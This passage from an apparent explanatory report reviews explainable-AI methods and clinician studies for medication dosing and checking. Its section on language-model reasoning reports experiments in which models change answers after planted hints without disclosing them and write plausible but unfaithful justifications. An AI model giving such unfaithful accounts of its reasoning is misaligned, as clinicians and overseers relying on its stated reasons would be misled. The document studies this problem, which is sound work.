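LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real patient. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe how the model behaves for patients very like this one. Unlike Shapley values, they need not add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

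The 1,600 mg example shows the pharmacist that kidney function pulled the dose down and weight pushed it up. It does not show whether 1,600 mg is safe, whether 15 mg per unit is the right adjustment, or what information the model lacks, such as the site of the infection or that the kidneys are getting worse. A badly fitted model produces a table that looks just as clear. Kim, Cho and colleagues calculated SHAP values for a random forest whose reported results imply that only about one in eight of the patients it flagged went on to have an adverse drug event.

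### How attributions can mislead

The shares depend on the comparison group. Suppose the supplier compares the same patient with the average intensive care patient, whose kidney clearance is 30 units lower than the general average. The average dose falls by 450 mg to 1,550 mg. The patient is now only 10 units below average, so kidney function contributes −150 mg instead of −600 mg, even though the model, the patient and the 1,600 mg dose are unchanged. A display that omits the comparison group can make a decisive factor look minor.

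Correlated inputs cause a harder problem. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the general-purpose version of SHAP assumes that inputs are independent. In patients they rarely are. For example, creatinine and estimated kidney filtration both reflect kidney function. When the software varies one without the other, it creates patients who could not exist and bases the explanation on the model's output for them. Correlation also makes the division of credit somewhat arbitrary. One model might attribute the whole −600 mg to filtration, while another that recommends the same doses splits it equally between filtration and creatinine.

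The Korean data show how this can confuse a reader. SHAP ranked creatinine, estimated filtration and a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease as substantial contributors to the random forest's predictions. In the logistic regression, only the diagnosis was independently associated with adverse drug events. The results are compatible because SHAP describes what one model uses, while the regression estimates what each measurement adds once the others are known. But a pharmacist who saw only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about creatinine. A display can avoid much of this confusion by adding up the contributions of related inputs and showing a single figure for kidney function.

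Different attribution methods can also give different but correct explanations of the same prediction. For example, a model might recommend 1,000 mg for everyone whose kidney clearance is below 30, including a patient whose clearance is 15. SHAP compares him with an average patient, who gets 2,000 mg, and attributes the whole reduction to his kidney function. LIME looks at small changes around his clearance of 15, which don't affect the dose, so it may give kidney function no weight.

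Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, studied how clinicians react to such conflicts. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Participants saw two cases in which the warning was correct. In the first, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and none of the other method's three factors matched it. In the second, both methods identified the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

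The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and three said that different evidence can lead to the same decision. That is reasonable for an alert, because clinicians respond to one by examining the patient. But both alerts were correct, so we cannot tell from the interviews how clinicians would cope with conflicting reasons for a wrong one. No pharmacists took part, and one senior doctor's trust did not extend to medicines: "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

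Twelve of the 14 also said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. If a supplier can choose among explanation methods that give different reasons, it could pick the one whose reasons clinicians find most agreeable, even if those reasons don't describe the model best. A pharmacy department should ask which method the supplier uses, and why, before looking at sample explanations.

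### Altered inputs and similar patients

A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. In the invented example, the dose would rise from 1,600 to 1,900 mg if the patient's kidney clearance were 20 units higher, and fall to 1,300 mg if it were 20 units lower. This helps a pharmacist who suspects that the creatinine result lags behind the patient's real condition see how much the lag could affect the dose.

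Counterfactuals cause trouble when the software can change any input. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed three explanations of one heart-failure prediction to 15 German clinicians, 12 of them cardiologists. Six participants at first misread the counterfactuals, a table of three alternative scenarios, as the patient's results over time. One cardiologist rejected a scenario with a sodium level of 155 as impossible. He also warned that another, in which higher haemoglobin lowered the risk, might tempt someone to order an unnecessary transfusion. A counterfactual describes how the model's output would change if an input were different, which is not evidence that treating the patient to change that value would help. For dosing, the safest inputs to vary are those the pharmacist has reason to doubt, such as an old weight or a creatinine that is still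 rising.

Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked SHAP first, mostly because they could read the bar chart quickly. The third method, Anchors, states a rule that is sufficient for the prediction, such as two laboratory values above set limits. Ten participants found it too simple to be very useful. A larger American study found a similar order. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 nurses and doctors to rate explanations of a deterioration model from −2 to +2. Attribution scored 0.54 for increasing their trust in the prediction, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30.

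These differences are small, and the ratings do not show that attribution leads to better decisions, which would take experiments to test. In all five American cases, the model predicted high risk and an expert had confirmed that the patient looked high-risk, so any added trust went to a prediction the expert agreed with. The findings on how much to show may be more useful to a designer. Thirty of the 39 wanted only the few most important factors, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation. Eight of the German clinicians also wanted a combination, and one suggested showing SHAP by default with the counterfactuals a click away.

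A system can also explain a dose by showing similar past patients. The software finds the earlier patients whose model inputs are closest to this patient's and lists their doses and blood levels. It might report that of the 20 most similar patients who received about 1,600 mg a day, 13 reached the target range, five exceeded it and two fell short (again, invented figures). This gives pharmacists measured outcomes, which attribution cannot supply. However, patients who match on age, weight and creatinine may differ in ways the record omits, and their doctors may have chosen the dose because of those differences. The display should include all the nearest patients, since a supplier could make almost any dose look good by selecting a few.

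### Reasons and sources from a language model

An LLM can answer all four questions in fluent prose. Its explanation can be what researchers call plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader, without being faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what drove the output. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that an LLM writes before its answer, and conclude that this reasoning is not enough to explain a model's behaviour without further checks.

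One common test plants a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. The rate depends heavily on the test. When *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment with more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%. Even at that rate, the highest of the three, about one influenced answer in four came with no mention of the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that explanations from models trained to reason at length disclose such influences significantly better than those from other models.

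In an order review, the dose the doctor has already entered is the natural equivalent of the planted hint. An LLM might adopt that dose and then justify it by citing kidney function. A department can check for this by running the same cases with the doctor's dose removed.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six LLMs 150 medical exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. In one case, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a genetic syndrome in a newborn and cited her facial features and her heart defect. It gave the same answer when the facial features were removed, but a different one when the heart defect was removed.

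That result probably overstates the problem. A pharmacist who refuses a drug because the patient has both an allergy and kidney failure would still refuse it if the patient had only one of them, and both reasons would be sincere. An answer supported by several clues should stay the same when one is removed, which may be why removing a clue changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones (21.2% against 39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the model takes shortcuts, though they acknowledge that their test measures its behaviour and not its internal process. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) blanks out steps of the model's reasoning rather than facts in the question. It counts a step as causal only if the answer changes without it, so redundant steps would fail that test too.

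*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by also checking whether the written reasoning changes when the question does. In one item, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide to prevent acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of such edits. Keeping the answer was usually acceptable, because two clinicians judged the original still defensible for 98.5% of a sample of 197 edited questions. The reasoning is more worrying, because it described a case that was no longer in the question. Most of these models were small and none was among the leading systems of 2026, so the 72.9% figure should not be applied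 to a current product.

Unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, can still contain a sound argument. If the text gives the correct equation, the right creatinine and a dose that follows from them, the pharmacist has good grounds to accept the dose. But faithfulness matters for predicting the model's next answer. If the model's explanation is that it lowered a dose for weak kidneys, but it actually repeated a common dose, it will give that same dose to a patient whose kidneys are much worse. The department can test for this before using the model by changing the creatinine in a set of cases and checking whether both the dose and the stated reason change as they should.

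Citations need the same suspicion. Many LLM tools search a collection of documents and write an answer from the passages they retrieve. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that this approach works well for precise facts in medical records, such as medications and laboratory values. But a linked guideline can be real and still not contain the claim, or it may give advice for adults when the patient is a child. Accuracy scores may not reveal these faults. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which describes a medical LLM trained to ground its reasoning in evidence, removing the training rewards for faithfulness raised the fabrication rate from 4.7% to 28.5%, while accuracy fell by only about a third of a percentage point. Showing the exact passage beside the dose, with the document's date and the patients it covers, helps a pharmacist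 more than a list of references at the end.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Many of these failures arise because developers add an explanation to a model that people cannot understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that in areas such as health care they should instead build interpretable models from the start. An added explanation simplifies the original model. If it matched that model in every case, nobody would need the original, and where the two differ, it misleads the user about the decision she is trying to check. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so they cannot know whether they needed an opaque one.

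The usual objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee describe a tension between accuracy and readability, since complex models are often the most accurate on large datasets. A more accurate dose could help a patient more than one that is easier to understand. Warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose varies widely between patients, is a fair test. Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 studies of it in *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* and noted that linear formulas cannot capture nonlinear relationships. In one study of 413 patients, a complex model predicted the ideal dose for 95.9% of those in the middle dose range, compared with 54.6% for a formula from an international consortium.

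The advantage is less certain than it looks. Those 413 patients were a uniform group, which favours a model fitted to them over a formula meant for many populations. In another study, a neural network reached 70.0% accuracy and a Bayesian method 53.9%. But the network's accuracy was only 51.7% before the researchers added data on how values changed over time, so its lead may come more from the extra data than from its complexity. A random forest also predicted doses more accurately than doctors in internal testing, with an average error of 1.0 mg against 1.3 mg, but on outside data both had an error of 1.8 mg.

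The Korean study of adverse drug events supports Rudin more directly. Of the three models, logistic regression was best at ranking patients by risk, scoring 0.705 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the researchers chose the random forest, which had better overall accuracy, and then needed SHAP to explain it. Haas and colleagues tested only added explanations, but they also recommend interpretable models where feasible.

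Rudin's argument is weaker for the bottle check, because no short equation can identify a tablet from a photograph, and the pharmacist can look at the tablet herself. The argument is strong for vancomycin, because readable pharmacokinetic models already exist, and the opaque *Nephrocast-V* only roughly matched a pharmacist who used one. A supplier that offers an opaque dosing model should therefore have to show how a readable one performed on the same patients. If the two perform almost equally well, the department should buy the readable one.

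## Testing whether explanations lead to better decisions

A pharmacist who sees why a system recommends 1,600 mg of vancomycin may like the system more, order a different dose, or make a better decision. Each can happen without the others, so it matters which one a study measured. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted an AI system more, and felt more confident in their own diagnoses, when it explained its findings. These changes in how clinicians feel are improvements only if the diagnoses are accurate enough to justify the extra confidence.

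To measure what clinicians do, researchers often calculate how far they move towards the advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

If a pharmacist planned to order 1,000 mg but orders 1,300 mg after seeing the system's recommendation of 1,600 mg, the order has moved 300 mg across a 600 mg gap, so the influence is 0.5. This change improves the decision only if the higher dose suits the patient better. Testing accuracy requires a right answer to compare with. It also requires separate results for right and wrong advice, because an explanation that persuades everyone to follow the system will raise average accuracy whenever the system is usually right.

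### Explained doses in intensive care

The experiment closest to vancomycin dosing comes from intensive care. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 doctors to choose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor had four practice cases and 12 that counted, drawn from 24 patients in a hospital database. In some cases the doctor saw only the patient's data. In others the screen also showed the range of doses that earlier doctors had given similar patients, an AI system's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

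The system, AI Clinician, was trained on the records of 17,083 patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average.

| Added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid dose | Average shift in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL/h | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
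| AI doses | 90 mL/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 mL/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

These figures show how far, in either direction, prescriptions moved from the doses that doctors chose with no advice. Seeing the AI's doses changed prescriptions significantly, with or without an explanation, while seeing other doctors' doses did not. The explanation did not measurably increase the AI's influence. Doctors took only slightly longer with it, at 83 seconds per case compared with 79 for the AI's doses alone.

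The doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings did not stay closer to the explained doses. Enthusiasm for AI before the experiment did not predict how closely they followed the advice either. A pharmacy department that demonstrates a product and then asks staff whether the explanations were useful will therefore learn little about how staff will use them.

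Experts disagree about the best doses in sepsis, so Nagendran and colleagues could not score the prescriptions as right or wrong. They also suggest that the recommendation alone may already have changed the doctors' prescriptions as much as the doctors were willing to change them. The explanation was also weak because it indicated why a patient belonged to a group, but not why that group should receive a particular dose. Several doctors commented that the listed features made little physiological sense.

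The same team then studied where doctors direct their attention. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. They chose doses, saw safe or unsafe advice from a fictional AI system, and could then revise them. The screen showed four explanations at once: similar cases from the training data, the most important features, information on mortality, and a comparison of the values the system assigned to different doses.

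Doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could be chance. The doctors seem to have noticed a strange dose and looked closely at it, without clearly turning to the explanation for help. However, Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to rule out extra attention to the explanations. Even extra attention would not show that the explanations helped, since a doctor can study one for a long time and still accept a bad dose.

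The ratings again did not match the doctors' behaviour. The similar training cases scored 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general. Yet the doctors looked at them more, relative to the space they took up, than at any of the other three explanations, perhaps because they were hard to understand.

Clinicians may not open optional explanations. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals decided whether patients in 12 written cases could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. When explanations were available, the clinicians used them only 9% of the time. They could still identify and ignore incorrect advice. The experiment compared explained AI advice with no AI advice, so it cannot show what the explanations contributed, but explanations used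 so rarely can't have contributed much. The researchers expect trust to come mainly from clinical evidence that the system works.

### Wrong antidepressants, with reasons

Researchers can score drug choices when experts agree on the best and worst options. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each worked through 17 scenarios built from five fictional patients, five without advice and 12 in which a simulated system recommended a drug. A panel of five specialists had already judged eight of the recommendations right and four wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with a history of hypertensive heart disease. The clinician's own choice scored 1 if the panel considered it one of the best, 0.5 if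 fair and 0 if poor.

The recommendations came with one of three explanations or none. The placebo explanation was only a note that the system used the patient's diagnosis codes. The feature-based explanation highlighted four facts from the patient's history. The third gave prescribing rules written by experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Without any advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

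| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Right advice did not significantly improve clinicians' scores compared with no advice, whatever the explanation. When wrong advice came with four facts from the patient's history, the score fell significantly, by about a quarter, to 0.262. The explanation failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but the experiment does not show that it made their decisions worse. They scored 0.298 when the same wrong advice came with no explanation, and the difference between those two scores was not significant.

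The simulated system would have scored 0.667 by itself. Clinicians who had its advice averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without it, because they ignored much of the right advice and followed some of the wrong advice. Their confidence stayed between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

Jacobs and colleagues also found that clinicians who knew more about machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful. Yet those who described themselves as extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all.

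### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these experiments were short lists and charts. LLMs can write a fluent paragraph about the individual case, which might inform readers better or only persuade them more. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

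Members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten. Participants saw its prediction alone, with a heat map of the image regions that influenced it, with similar images, or with a written explanation from GPT-4V, an LLM that can interpret images. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to their accuracy.

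| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM explanation had the best average result because participants followed the AI more and the AI was usually right. That average is misleading because the effect depended on whether the AI was right, as the other two columns show. Compared with the bare prediction, the explanation raised results by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong.

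The text therefore helps only if the AI is accurate enough. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the AI would have to be right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (6.5 + 4.8)). This assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If losing a correct answer did five times as much harm as gaining one did good, the threshold would rise to about 87% (32.5 ÷ (32.5 + 4.8)), which is higher than the AI's accuracy in this experiment.

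The doctors had a harder task, which was to diagnose many different skin diseases from photographs and type in their own answers. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the LLM explanation by 17.7, though the difference between the two may be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, whichever type of explanation they saw.

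Xu and colleagues credit the doctors' medical knowledge. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author explains that clinicians compare the AI's answer with a diagnosis they have already made, whereas non-experts may base their whole opinion on the explanation. The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which supports this account.

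But the doctors may have seemed resistant partly because the photographs were difficult. Wrong advice lowers accuracy only by overturning a right answer, and doctors who were right about one time in nine had few right answers to lose. A critical care pharmacist choosing a vancomycin dose usually has a sound plan that bad advice could spoil. The doctors were also not completely resistant. When the AI's answer came before their own, LLM explanations produced the largest rise, 19 points, in the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right.

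The LLM text did give doctors a better sense of which diagnoses to doubt. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with it (r = 0.49) than without AI (r = 0.08). That could be useful in a pharmacy, where a doubtful pharmacist can call a colleague or order another blood level.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an LLM system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to those sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

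Whether the physicians changed their minds depended heavily on the sources. When the physician was wrong and the system was right, the physician adopted the system's answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if none did. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases (35%) if at least one source seemed to support the system's answer, and in 23 of 25 (92%) if none did.

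The groups with wrong advice are small, and the support was not randomly assigned. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, despite instructions to judge the two separately. No group saw the answers without sources, so the rise in accuracy may come more from the answers than from the citations.

Refusing unsupported answers was also sometimes a mistake. In the 75 unsupported cases where either the physician or the system was right, the system was right in 50. The physicians avoided 23 of its errors in this group but rejected 33 correct answers. A poor citation gives a pharmacist good reason to look the dose up elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that the dose is wrong.

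### Why ease of checking matters

A likely reason for these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it lets the reader easily check the answer, and misleads when it only makes the answer sound plausible. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 mg of vancomycin a day and shows a clearance of 2 litres an hour, a predicted AUC of 500, and the creatinine result it used. The pharmacist can check the AUC by dividing 1,000 by 2 in her head, and can compare the creatinine with this morning's result to see whether the system used last week's. If the system instead shows a sentence about balancing effective treatment against the patient's reduced kidney function, she can't use it to check the dose, because it would fit 500 mg or 1,500 mg equally well.

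A good test of an explanation is whether it would look different if the answer were wrong. The four facts from the patient's history in the antidepressant experiment fail this test, because they were true whichever drug the system recommended. A prescribing rule is more useful to a knowledgeable reader, who can check whether it applies to this patient and whether a more important rule overrides it. The scores fit this account, since wrong advice did the least harm when it came with rules, but the differences between explanations were too small to prove it.

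GPT-4V's explanations had the same weakness as the four facts. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's prediction, and it wrote reasons to match, even when the prediction was wrong. When the AI called a harmless but unusual mole melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half didn't match the other. Xu and colleagues note that the explanations rarely invented features. Instead, the explanations presented ambiguous features as if they clearly met the criteria for cancer. A dermatologist could look at the mole and disagree, but a member of the public had no easy way to check, and the text may even have changed what they saw in the photograph.

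In the citation experiment, Chanda and colleagues had three physicians rate the sources for 192 questions. Their percentages imply that the majority found a supporting source for 143 of the system's 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). The odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1 overall and 13 to 1 when the majority found support. The physicians were therefore reasonable to take support seriously, but a department should not treat a supporting citation as proof, because nearly half of the wrong answers had one too.

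Checking also has to take less work than working out the answer independently. A pharmacist who spends ten minutes on a new vancomycin dose will gain from a display that she can verify in one minute. When the answer is easy to inspect, as in the bottle check, a good photograph may be the best explanation. She can compare the tablet with the reference picture in seconds, and a paragraph about the tablet's colour and imprint would only give her more to read.

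Feature attribution displays can reveal a wrong or missing input, but not whether the model adjusted for an input correctly. This may be one reason they had so little effect in the intensive care experiment.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) found that explanations were associated with more accurate final decisions among lay readers of radiology reports, even after controlling for whether the AI's prediction was correct. Explanations can therefore help people without expertise. But the association doesn't show whether the explanations helped readers reject wrong predictions or mainly persuaded them to accept correct ones.

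### The case for explanations

Defenders of explanations can fairly object that researchers have mostly tested crude ones. Nagendran and colleagues place feature importance at the lower end of what cognitive scientists would consider an adequate explanation. None of these experiments tested the display that the Mayo Clinic pharmacists asked for, which would show predicted drug levels under both their own dose and the system's. If explanations help more when they are easier to check, that display should do better than a list of features, because pharmacists can compare its prediction with the next blood test.

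The cases were also artificial. Doctors worked from written cases, photographs or a mannequin, so their decisions could not harm a patient. They could not re-examine a patient an hour later, or learn over several weeks which of the system's reasons tended to be sound. People might read explanations more carefully when a real patient is at risk, but a pharmacist with 40 orders waiting might read them less, having less time than a study volunteer.

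Another objection, and the most important one here, is that the participants were mainly doctors. Pharmacists routinely check other people's prescriptions, which might make them better at using reasons to find errors, or just as easily make them impatient with text that adds nothing new. A search found no trial that gave pharmacists the same recommendations with and without reasons, although one may exist. The closest is *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a bottle-check trial that varied whether pharmacists could see how certain the AI was, not whether they could see its reasons.

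One small study, which was open to pharmacists, is more favourable to explanations. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 health professionals whether to admit ten fictional cancer patients with COVID-19. For the first five, participants saw an AI model's recommendation and a risk score. For the other five, they also saw where the patient stood among earlier patients and a SHAP chart of the factors behind the score.

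The explanations did not significantly change trust, satisfaction or understanding, but Wysocki and colleagues report that the explanations reduced automation bias, helped with ambiguous cases and taught less experienced staff about the field. For some participants, though, the explanations encouraged over-reliance by confirming what they already believed.

The evidence for the benefits is weak. Each half of the study included only one patient for whom the model was designed to be wrong, and the explained cases always came after the unexplained ones, so practice or a difference between the two patients could account for the improvement. Still, the two wrong cases show how an explanation might help. In both, the model recommended sending home a patient who needed admission because of recent chemotherapy, a risk it was not built to assess. A reader who saw that the SHAP chart included nothing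 about chemotherapy would have had a reason to overrule the model.

Explanations can also help people other than the pharmacist making the decision. Someone reviewing a month of refused doses has time to compare the reasons across patients and may notice, for example, that the system keeps using outdated weights. Trainees can work through an explained dose after the ward round. Neither use depends on busy staff opening the explanation when they make the decision, so the 9% figure from the antibiotic study is not evidence against them. Both uses do require the explanation to reflect how the model actually reached its recommendation. An invented reason would mislead the reviewer too, and the department might then try to fix the wrong fault.

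A trial for pharmacists would not be hard to design, but it would need to be large. Each pharmacist would see some recommendations with reasons and others without, in random order, and a known share of both would be wrong. If pharmacists followed wrong advice 35% of the time without reasons, the trial would need roughly 340 wrong-advice decisions in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 25%. At five such decisions per pharmacist in each condition, it would need nearly 70 pharmacists, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. By comparison, Chanda and colleagues had 48 decisions in which a physician whose own judgment was right received wrong advice.

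Few hospitals could run a trial of that size alone, but a department can test a display on a few dozen of its own past cases before buying it. The test should include wrong doses, each with the explanation the product would give for it. If pharmacists accept those doses as readily as the right ones, the department should ask the supplier to replace the persuasive text with information they can check, such as the inputs and predicted drug levels.

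## Showing how certain the system is

Some of the Mayo Clinic pharmacists wanted to know how likely their own vancomycin dose was to be too high. A percentage is quick to read and could show a pharmacist which recommendations need a closer look. But it helps only if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated when its stated certainty matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% certainty are right. For vancomycin, this could mean that among patients the system gives an 80% chance of reaching the target AUC, 80% reach it.

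A department can check this by grouping past recommendations by stated certainty and counting how many in each group were right. These figures are invented:

| Stated certainty | Recommendations | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| 75% | 200 | 120 | 60% |

The system is well calibrated in the first group and overconfident by 15 percentage points in the second. Suppliers may report only the average gap, weighted by the size of each group, which here is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. That figure is correct, but it hides the error in the doubtful cases, where the pharmacist most needs the percentage, so the department should ask for the whole table.

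A useful certainty figure has to be well calibrated, and it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The AI in the Michigan bottle check gave the right recommendation for 82 of 100 bottles. A screen that showed "82% certain" beside every bottle would have been perfectly calibrated on that set, but it would not have helped anyone decide which bottles to check twice.

### Fifty predictions for each photograph

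The University of Michigan team designed its certainty display with pharmacists. In the focus groups described in *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (2023), eight pharmacists asked for probability scores and an "unsure" option alongside "accept" and "reject". Most liked the idea that low certainty would trigger a human check, but they could not agree on the threshold. Some also worried that colleagues would interpret the same number differently.

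The AI is a neural network that identifies the drug in a photograph by its National Drug Code, the number that identifies each drug product in the United States. Such a network normally gives the same probabilities every time it processes the same photograph. To measure uncertainty, the team used random dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's connections. The software analyses each photograph 50 times, with different connections off each time, producing 50 slightly different sets of probabilities. It then picks the drug with the highest average probability.

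The histogram shows the 50 probabilities for that drug. If they are all close to 100%, the pharmacist sees a single green bar. If they vary widely, she sees a flatter spread in several colours, which means the identification depends on which connections happened to be on.

The 50 predictions can agree and still be wrong, because they all come from one network trained on one set of photographs and can share a mistake. None of the three papers on the experiment gives calibration figures for the histogram. The researchers added extra errors to the test, so even a model that was calibrated in normal use would have looked overconfident.

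### The Michigan experiment

Between January and May 2023, thirty American pharmacists each checked 100 bottles with the AI's help and 100 without it, in random order. When the AI helped, 15 of them saw only four checkmarks comparing the tablet with the label, and the other 15 also saw the histogram. Each set checked with the AI's help included 24 misfilled bottles.

The main paper, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, reports how often the pharmacists made the right decision:

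| Bottles in the aided set | Unaided | Checkmarks only | Checkmarks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it (2) | not reported separately | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The paper also explains why it gives the AI's accuracy as 79% rather than 82%. The AI made 82 correct recommendations but only 79 correct identifications, because for three misfilled bottles it misidentified the tablet but still correctly recommended rejecting those bottles.

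Both kinds of help raised overall accuracy, and the checkmarks alone raised it most. But overall accuracy treats a wrong drug sent to a patient as no worse than a correct bottle held back. Separating the two errors changes the ranking. These averages follow from the percentages above:

| Errors per pharmacist in 100 bottles | Unaided | Checkmarks only | Checkmarks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
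| Wrong drugs released | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Correct bottles rejected | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

With the histogram, pharmacists released about one fewer wrong drug and needlessly rejected about two more correct ones than with the checkmarks alone. Most pharmacists would accept that tradeoff.

When the AI raised a false alarm by rejecting a correct bottle, pharmacists in both groups accepted the bottle less often than they accepted correct bottles without help. The photographs may explain part of this drop, because the team took the false alarms from images that the AI had misidentified, and some of those may be hard for people too.

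Pharmacists who saw the histogram were faster on average in all four situations (4.8 to 7.6 seconds) than those who saw only checkmarks (5.1 to 9.3 seconds). Checkmarks alone saved no time compared with working unaided.

Tsai and colleagues used webcams to track where the pharmacists looked. When the AI's help was available, 19% to 26% of their steady looks went to its part of the screen. They still looked at the filled bottle at least as often, and those with the histogram looked at the bottle more, about 5.1 times per check compared with 4.4 unaided. They also looked at the bottle for longer when the advice was wrong (a median of 1.30 seconds, compared with 0.81 when it was right). Half of the checks with the histogram ended with a look at the histogram, and 24% ended with a look at the filled bottle, compared with 66% of unaided checks. Many pharmacists may have used the histogram to confirm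 a decision they had already made.

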